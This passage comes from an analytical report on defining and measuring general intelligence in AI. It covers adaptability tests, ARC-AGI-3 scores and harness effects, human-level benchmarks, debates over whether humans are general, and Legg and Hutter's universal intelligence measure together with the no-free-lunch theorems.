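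A second proposal was to remove a whole field from the training data. For example, developers might filter out complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, and then give the model the problems that led people to create the field. The commenter who suggested this thought the result would be significant evidence, though not proof. Ruthenis called it a useful pursuit, but had argued in the essay that inventing a field is too high a bar. Most people could not do it, so a model's failure would be little evidence that it lacks general intelligence. A success would also be open to question if the remaining data on neighbouring fields still contained some of the removed ideas.

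Ruthenis described another test, in which developers would train a model on everything people knew up to a certain year and see whether it could make later discoveries. If the interval between the cutoff and a discovery is short, the discovery may need only two facts that were already on record. A biologist who didn't know the relevant physics would have to work it out from first principles, whereas a language model may have read both literatures and can combine them. If the interval is long, say from 1940 to 2020, combining known facts won't be enough, but most people would fail as well. Some interval in between should work, but Ruthenis didn't know how to find it.

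A later version tries to avoid this dilemma. The tester picks an obscure branch of mathematics with few practical uses, so that the model is unlikely to have absorbed it from other material. The training data stops at an early date, and the tester then leads the model through the later discoveries one by one. Each step is small but the total distance is large, so the model can reach the end only by reusing concepts it formed earlier. This is probably the best of the designs, because it directly tests whether a system can build on its own ideas. Its main weakness is that the tester chooses the steps, so a person supplies much of the route.

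### What has happened to the board-game prediction

The closest test to Ruthenis's board-game proposal is a small pilot experiment in Lunt's *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* (2025). Lunt invented three games, each loosely based on a familiar one, and recruited five friends and relatives. The people counted as a single player, and each of them played any given game at most once. The other players were four OpenAI models and a program that moved at random. On every turn, each model received the rules, the earlier positions and a list of legal moves. Each pair of players played each game once, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

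| Invented game | Based on | GPT-5, points out of 5 | People, points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fantastical Chess | Chess | 4 | 4.5 |
| Shove | Go on a small board | 5 | 4 |
| Hugs and Kisses | Connect 4 | 5 | 1 |

Lunt estimated that only Fantastical Chess was about as complex as Ruthenis required. The people finished half a point ahead in that game, but each pairing played only once, so the margin means almost nothing. Fantastical Chess is also related to chess, so Ruthenis could object that it was not different enough.

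Lunt concluded that the models had improved at straightforward calculation but not at discovering new strategies. The best evidence came from watching the games. One person kept losing her own pieces at Shove, worked out what was going wrong and came back to win, while the models seemed to follow the same obvious strategies throughout. However, if the models had relied on remembered strategies, they should have done better at the traditional games, but GPT-5 scored 13 points out of 15 on those and 14 on the invented ones.

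More capable models have since attempted ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without rules or a stated goal. A model scores 100 percent if it completes every level with no more actions than a baseline set by first-time human players. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 with the standard harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. The news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the model scored 99.9 percent with a different harness.

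The higher score is hard to reconcile with the spirit of Ruthenis's prediction unless GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence. The model learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as first-time players, and it had to discover rules that Ruthenis's test would have supplied. However, the result does not meet the prediction's exact conditions. It is unclear how complex these games are compared with chess, and nobody has measured how much they resemble games in the training data.

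The effect of the harness also shows why a sudden rise in scores is poor evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.33 to 95.35 percent on the public games without changing the model, so no general mechanism can have appeared inside it between the two scores. Their harness has the model write a program describing how each game works, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. If the harness counts as part of the system, then people supplied one of the system's most useful heuristics.

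Hardly any result on a new board game could refute Ruthenis's binary view. If a model passed the test without improving itself rapidly, Ruthenis could call it a weak general intelligence, which the view allows for. Ruthenis could also reject the pass because the game was too simple or too familiar. The result could still show that one system learns new games faster than another.

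## Whether human level is the right yardstick

Ruthenis's board-game test and ARC-AGI-3 both compare machines with people, as most tests of general intelligence do at some point. The comparison can serve three different purposes.

People can serve as a pass mark, so that a machine isn't generally intelligent until it does at least as well as they do on all, or nearly all, of a list of tasks. People can also serve as a unit of measurement. If a system beats 70 percent of adults on a test, we know how well it did, but not how well it needs to do. Finally, people can serve as an example. They are the one kind of mind that most researchers agree is general, so they show that general intelligence is possible and give some idea of what it looks like.

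Human level can serve as a pass mark, an example of generality or a unit of measurement, and most objections to it affect only one of these uses. If no living person could pass a proposed test, the pass mark is probably too high, but the test could still be used to compare a machine with people. If people turn out to be narrow specialists, they are a poor example of generality, but their performance could still be a usable unit, just as horsepower is. And if a machine's score doesn't mean what the same score would mean in a person, the unit is faulty, even if the pass mark is sensible.

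### Definitions that set a bar

Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, set the bar at a well-educated adult, and score machines on tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. The ten abilities they test come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis. One version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities, and according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones.

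| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

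Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others in August.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten scores equally but accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 without being able to store any new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes recombining the scores so that weak areas count for more. The weights also matter for adaptability, because the item called adaptation is worth one point out of a hundred. It asks the test taker to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt, and GPT-5 didn't earn the point.

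In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions. Performance is how a system compares with people on a task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a narrow Virtuoso.

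The level below Competent is "Emerging", for systems that equal or slightly beat an unskilled person. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and Gemini at this level. The comparison group changes from unskilled people to skilled ones between Emerging and Competent. If "skilled" means people who practise the task, a Competent general system would have to match the average translator, accountant and programmer.

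Scientific American also points out that the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human benchmarks. Another complaint is that the scale has only two values for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer five levels, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as depending on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. These levels still measure breadth rather than adaptability.

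In March 2026, Google DeepMind returned to the problem with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, executive functions such as planning, and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to the machine and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the machine beats on each faculty.

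This framework mainly uses human performance as a unit of measurement. It describes some landmarks, such as beating the human median or reaching the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, but doesn't call either of them AGI. Learning, the faculty closest to adaptability, makes up a tenth of the profile. So far the profiles are only illustrations that Burnell and colleagues drew for imaginary systems. They say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, so learning is among the hardest faculties to score.

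Other definitions compare machines with people at paid work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", in which a machine must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so the test can track partial success as well as determine whether a machine passes. Nilsson hoped to pass it with systems that could be taught any of thousands of jobs, instead of with a separate machine for each.

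In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that definitions like these contain a judgement about what is worth doing. A parent and a paid nanny may spend the day doing much the same things, but these definitions count only the nanny's work. Morris and colleagues also rejected economic value as the sole standard. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a narrow technology can be very profitable, as the iPhone was, so income is a poor sign of generality. Still, an employer or a finance ministry may care much more about the share of jobs that machines can do than about a score for working memory.

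### One person against the whole list

Clearing a bar on every task is much harder than clearing it on any one task. Suppose a test covers ten abilities and sets the bar at the human median for each. Half of all people clear the bar on any one ability, but if the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would clear it on all ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, which raises that share. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of abilities, one person in eleven would clear the bar on all ten. With a hundred such abilities, the share would fall to one in 101.

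At that correlation, ten in eleven people would fall below the median on at least one of the ten faculties in the framework of Burnell and colleagues, who describe a machine with such a profile as having significant cognitive weaknesses.

To avoid an impossible standard, Hendrycks and colleagues choose abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and explicitly not the combined knowledge of all such people. But they say a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a degree. Their sample questions include the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal 1. Many graduates would get at least one of these wrong.

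People can fall below the median on some faculties, and a definition can allow for this by requiring human level on most tasks instead of all of them. It then needs a number for "most", and that number determines who passes. This problem arises only with a pass mark, since a profile can still describe the abilities of a person or machine that falls below the median on three faculties.

Human level also changes over time. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that children now learn calculus and programming, which would have been impossible for anybody a few hundred years ago. Lupyan doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than adults of the past, because societies have accumulated knowledge and changed what they teach. The same machine could therefore reach human level in one century and fall short of it in another. Anyone who measures machines against people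 has to specify which people and from what period.

### General without being human-level

Even a well-chosen bar might measure the wrong thing, because a mind can be general without performing at human level. Evolution gave people specialised abilities for walking, throwing, recognising faces and guessing what others intend. A mind without those abilities might learn a huge variety of subjects, but slowly and to a modest standard. It would fail any human-level test, but it could still be far more general than a chimpanzee. The imagined quick learner from the first section is a milder example. After practice it passes every task up to level six, so if people can reach level eight, it is general across the whole range of subjects but below human level in all of them.

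Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* uses the history of computing to make a similar point about language models. ENIAC, completed in 1945, was slow, unreliable, and had very little memory. But people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose in a way that earlier machines were not. Later computers improved on its performance, but ENIAC was already general-purpose.

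The comparison shows that a machine can be both general and weak. It is less useful for deciding whether a particular language model is general, because nobody has an exact criterion for a general mind like the one computer scientists have for a general-purpose computer.

An AI might also be more general than people, for instance by building itself new faculties suited to programming, while people have to program with brains that evolved for other purposes. Such an AI would get full marks on a list of human tasks, but the list wouldn't measure its abilities beyond those tasks. Burnell and colleagues note that AI systems already have some abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with laser pulses and producing images directly.

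*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which surpass people in a few applications but remain far below them elsewhere. Such a system never passes through a stage that "human-level" describes well. Schneider uses these systems to criticise the common picture of AI progressing linearly from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence.

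### Whether people are general at all

All of this treats people as a good example of generality. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, deny that people are general. They consider two reasons for thinking otherwise. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because each relies on a definition of generality based on what humans do.

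In their view, evolution made people good at whatever mattered for survival in the physical world. Walking feels easier to us than chess but is harder for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. If human abilities were really general, we might expect what is hard for people to match what is hard for machines more closely.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player of all time. Carlsen is the furthest human adaptation has gone in chess, yet a modern programmer can quite easily write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, and that humans as a species are bad at it.

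The chess example is a fair warning about using human performance as a unit of measurement. "Better than 99.99 percent of people" sounds nearly perfect, but in chess it is far from the best possible play. The example is much weaker evidence that people aren't general. Carlsen could have learned law or carpentry instead, unlike most of the programs that beat him. The example shows that human learning plateaus at a modest level in one field, not how many fields people can learn.

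The same argument took place on the forum LessWrong in 2014. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* claimed that people are very far from general, since they would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated computing machine chosen at random. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could do that, and pointed out that people specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution produced no specialist species. Another commenter suggested that the closest thing to general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which isn't intelligent about anything by itself but produces specialised abilities as needed. If so, someone whose skills are specialised can still be general in what they can learn.

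Hassabis also appealed to learning in his reply to LeCun, arguing that a brain can in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if this is true, brains have limited time, memory and attention, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis doesn't deny that real brains are limited, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that people can learn "a wide range of incredible things". They disagree about which problems to count. Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that people, like every other physical system, are narrow across all possible problems. But people have the widest range of any known species on the problems that people or animals have ever had a reason to solve, so they are an example of a high degree of generality,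 though not of its upper limit.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to give up generality as a goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They sort existing definitions into those about doing tasks and those about learning them, and prefer learning partly because it is easier to measure. A definition based on doing requires a test for every one of an endless list of tasks, while learning has a natural measure in how quickly a system picks up new ones.

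They judge definitions by whether the goal is feasible, whether the definition is consistent and whether anyone can assess progress. They consider the definition based on a well-educated adult inconsistent because it calls human abilities general. They think progress can't be assessed under OpenAI's definition because the amount of work that would need testing keeps growing. Chollet's definition is the closest to their own, but they reject it as inconsistent too, and they disagree with his wish to benchmark progress against human intelligence.

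Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal still uses human performance as the bar. Superhuman adaptable intelligence must be able to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. This is stricter than requiring parity on every human task, though the machine may learn each task before it has to meet the standard. They leave "useful" undefined, and they measure adaptation by speed, which is hard to interpret without a target level of performance.

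They argue persuasively for the advantages of specialised systems, and they say the AI that folds proteins shouldn't also fold laundry. But a system that could learn either job would be more adaptable than one that could learn only protein folding, even if its owner never used it for both.

### Why people remain a useful comparison

For many practical purposes, people are the obvious comparison. An employer deciding whether to use a machine wants to know how it compares with the person who would otherwise do the work. Offices, laws and software are also designed for people, so a machine that lacks a common human ability may fail at something nobody thought to check. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They admit that researchers still need to establish how each faculty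 relates to practical work.

Assessing risk usually calls for a narrower comparison than a full human profile. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one able to engineer a pandemic and one able to run sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A machine could be dangerous in one of these ways and still score badly on hearing or long-term memory.

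*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a mind's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored out of 100. A balanced mind at (10, 10, 10) has a power of 1,000, while a lopsided one at (100, 5, 5) has 2,500. If the two take equal effort to build, the lopsided one is the greater worry, even though multiplying the scores was supposed to favour balance. So a government that waits for all-round human-level ability may act too late.

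People can also check a system against a stated human standard. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their tasks clearly enough for anyone to grade a system by hand and publish the result. In AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, some of them argue that a precise definition lets forecasters have an "apples-to-apples debate", even if it isn't quite what everyone means by AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for naming its comparison group and drawing on a century of experience with human testing. It finds one important ambiguity, whether a system passes if it performs well only when prompted.

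The main doubt about using human performance as the unit is whether a score means the same thing for a machine. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that does well on the bar exam can't necessarily do what a person with the same result could. In 2003, a student project of about 960 lines of code beat the human average on some IQ tests by handling a few common types of question, but it could do nothing else. Its scores were correct, but unlike a person's, they didn't show what other abilities it had. Burnell and colleagues recommend private tasks and varied formats, which reduce this problem.

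### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that the language models of the time had already met the human standard. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They say that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but that we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, and clear non-cases, such as pocket calculators.

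They then remove requirements that no individual person meets, so a general intelligence needn't be perfect, master every field, work like a human mind or outdo people. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the evidence they consider in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery, which very few people achieve. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and pointed out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

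A few months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had placed GPT-5 only 57 percent of the way to AGI. The models weren't identical, but the two groups reached opposite conclusions mostly because they define "human-level" differently. Chen and colleagues ask whether a machine shows as much breadth and depth as we expect of an individual person, and they allow gaps because people have them too. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match humans on every ability in the profile, so a zero for memory storage rules it out.

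Several philosophers responded in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, which includes controlling a body, but accuse critics of anthropocentric bias for requiring one. Chen and colleagues had argued that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Will Conner replied that the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent. He thought a plausible account of general intelligence would require a system to transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively.

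Kenny Easwaran questioned the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set this doubt aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They cite Turing as an ally, but Easwaran wasn't convinced that Turing would have made the assumption, since his idea of universality applied to computation. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and colleagues for sliding from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and considers the question they ask a bigger problem than the details of their answer.

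Other critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) distinguishes what intelligence is from how we could detect it. Salvaggio, in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), thinks the claim assumes functionalism, a theory of mind. Tim Maudlin, in the Daily Nous discussion, gave the classic counterexample of an enormous look-up table with a stored reply for every possible typed input. The table would pass any test conducted by keyboard, but only its programmers would be intelligent.

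Chen and colleagues say we infer intelligence from behaviour in other people, so we should do the same for machines. Maudlin answers that we also know other people have human brains, which he considers relevant evidence. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that someone has been making convincing imitations.

Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. The look-up table is a problem for any definition that counts only correct answers, but much less of a problem for one that requires new situations. In practice, nobody could build such a table, so testing a machine on new tasks is still a good way to find out how much its builders prepared it for.

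In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have replaced this with success on known tests. They cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people. The skill carried over to photographs the birds hadn't seen before, but this didn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. The same caution applies to a language model's exam results, although good results in many unrelated fields are much better evidence than success at one task.

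Chen and colleagues consider the objection that language models need far more data than children to learn a concept. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one year. Elisa Freschi, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought this reply missed the size of the difference between an infant and a language model, which suggested to her that they learn in different ways. The reply is correct about skill at chess. But if both masters took up a new game, the one who learned chess in a year would probably be ahead after a month.

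## General over which tasks: universal intelligence and its weights

How general people are depends on which problems we count. To give any system a degree of generality, we have to specify the set of tasks and, because the system does better on some tasks than on others, the weight each task gets in the total.

The most ambitious proposal covers every computable problem and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to formalise the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Researchers still use their measure as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, treats intelligence as a continuum on this scale that ends with the theoretical agent AIXI, so it does not set an exact threshold for AGI.

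### Legg and Hutter's formula

In each round, an agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when the environment tosses two coins, and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count can notice this and change its guess.

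The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including ones that involve chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect from its whole interaction with μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
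- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, from the rule 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment always has many explanations that fit what it has seen. When simple environments count for more, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average.

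The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment could have intricate rules and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. Chess has a small weight because a program that encodes its rules is fairly long, and Deep Blue earns little reward in other tasks. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and tries a random action a tenth of the time. They were unsure about people, but thought they might not score much higher than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from the human senses.

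### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and their shortest programs on one reference machine are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Agent X scores 1 in A and 0 in B and C, while agent Y scores 0 in A and 1 in B and C. On a second reference machine, the shortest programs for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1 bits long.

| Environment | X's reward | Y's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
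|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

On the first machine, X leads by 0.5 to 0.375. On the second, Y leads by 0.75 to 0.125, though both agents behave as before.

A program's length depends on which operations the machine has built in. For example, Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

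Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. If an environment takes a million bits to describe, a 100-bit translator changes its K by at most 0.01%, but it can change the environment's weight, 2^-K, by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can distort scores. They describe an environment in which an agent gets a reward of 0 forever if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and the maximum reward forever otherwise. If this environment gets 99.9 percent of the weight and all the others share the rest, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different action can score at least 0.999. This weighting is formally legitimate because every computable environment still has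 some weight. Using a related construction, they proved that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as we like under some choice of the reference machine that sets the weights, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

These weightings are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how short a program other machines need to simulate them, but the stable ranking he was looking for does not exist. We could instead require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard machine.

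A short translator in one direction isn't much protection either. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum. It does this by assigning high probability to an environment that never again rewards an agent that deviates from the policy. Yet this machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

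### What the measure rewards

Legg and Hutter's description of intelligence is close to this report's notion of adaptability. They say that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence is more like the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. But their formula has no separate term for learning, so learning counts only if it increases reward.

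They compare two agents to show why timing matters. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every round. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900.

Under this formula, each environment determines when rewards arrive. Since the total reward cannot exceed 1, rewards have to shrink eventually, and they can shrink quickly. In one of Legg and Hutter's games, the reward for a correct move halves every round. An agent that gets no reward in the first ten rounds that offer one has lost 99.9 percent of the possible total.

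A fast learner therefore does well under this measure, but an agent that knew the right moves from the start does at least as well. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large look-up table, so long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments.

Leike and Hutter proved that such a table could score almost perfectly. They give distant rewards little weight, so an agent can store what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period, then repeat a single action forever, and score almost as well as AIXI. Under the definition based on producing heuristics, the same agent would have little general intelligence, because someone else had worked out all its moves.

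### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

According to a well-known objection, no measure like this can work because general learning is mathematically impossible. The objection relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains the theorem for search. It covers every possible function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of values. A search method chooses inputs one at a time, without repeats, and gets the function's value at each. We can score the method by any rule that uses only these values. If we average over all the functions with equal weight, every method has the same expected score after the same number of choices.

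A similar theorem holds for prediction. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with someone who predicts each morning for three days whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every method is therefore wrong half the time, so predicting that tomorrow will be like today does no better than predicting the opposite.

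The proof counts the functions that fit the data so far. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) shows that each possible value occurs equally often among them at any input not yet seen. For example, if the first two of three breakfasts were tasty, two histories remain, one in which the third is tasty and one in which it is not.

### Whether general intelligence is impossible

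Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue that any definition covering everything computable is "not feasible". But the theorems concern a uniform average, which Legg and Hutter do not use. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that if all functions are equally likely, we can learn nothing about new cases from training data. That assumption would rule out learning to play chess as much as learning in general. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that this contradicts our experience, because general assumptions about the world usually work well.

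Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the uniform result holds for a smaller set of problems. All the functions must be equally likely, and the set must be closed under permutation, which means that if it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's values among the inputs. For example, if a closed set contains a function that gives the height of the land at each point on a map, it must also contain every map with the same heights in scrambled positions, and most of those would look like random noise. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

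Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker conclusion that doesn't need the uniform average. For any method that learns from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. No such method is best everywhere, but one can still be more general than another. They cite results by Gordon Belot on predicting sequences, in which every method has a rival that succeeds wherever the original does and in other cases too. Having better methods without a best one fits a graded notion of generality very well.

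Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They are right that no physical system could be good at every computable task, but a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require this. The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, so a large enough finite set of the most heavily weighted environments leaves out as little of the total weight as we like, and a system can concentrate on that set.

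Wolpert argues that even if the real world isn't uniform, showing this doesn't tell us which method to use. A method's expected performance is the sum, over all problems, of the probability of each problem times the method's performance on it, so a method does well only if its strengths match the problems it faces. Wolpert also proves that if we average over every possible set of probabilities, all methods again perform equally well. In his view, Lattimore and Hutter have not refuted the theorems, because their preference for short programs is an assumption about which problems are likely.

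Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert misplaces the burden of proof. They argue that anyone who says all methods are equally good has to justify the uniform average, and that Wolpert has not done so. This is a good answer to the claim that general intelligence is impossible, but anyone who proposes a measure of generality must still defend its weights. As *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues, every claim about general learning explicitly or implicitly assumes some distribution of tasks.

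### Candidates for the weights

Weighting tasks by simplicity is the most neutral choice between species and cultures. It may also suit the real world to some extent. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems we care about share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to that structure.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's effort to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for their weights. Legg and Hutter's argument does have a gap here. Preferring simple explanations may be a good habit for a learner, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments should count for more when we grade the learner. Weighting by simplicity also requires choosing a reference machine.

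Another option is to weight tasks by how often they occur in the world. Legg and Veness suggest a reference machine that closely resembles reality, so that each challenge is as probable in the test as it is in life. A less demanding version would include three-dimensional space and basic physics. Either would be far harder to build than a simple reference machine.

Weighting environments by frequency instead of simplicity can reverse the ranking of two systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system is much better at driving, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

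Weighting tasks by frequency makes adaptability harder to measure. The most common situations are also the most familiar, so a system with a large stock of ready-made skills would earn most of the points. A tester could avoid this by excluding tasks the system has been prepared for and weighting the rest by frequency.

A third option is to weight tasks by their importance to people. Treating a heart attack matters more than tying a shoelace, although shoelaces come up more often. This is probably the right choice for someone deciding which system to buy or regulate. But people disagree about what is important, and the weights express their values. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid this, because they thought the mix of questions in human intelligence tests reflected the test writers' culture and theories.

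All three options assume that we can put performance in different environments on a single scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this assumption in Legg and Hutter's formula. We can rely on it less by checking how much a ranking depends on the weights. In the toy example, X beats Y only if environment A has more weight than B and C combined. An agent that does at least as well as another in every environment would rank at least as high under any choice of weights.

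### Computable approximations

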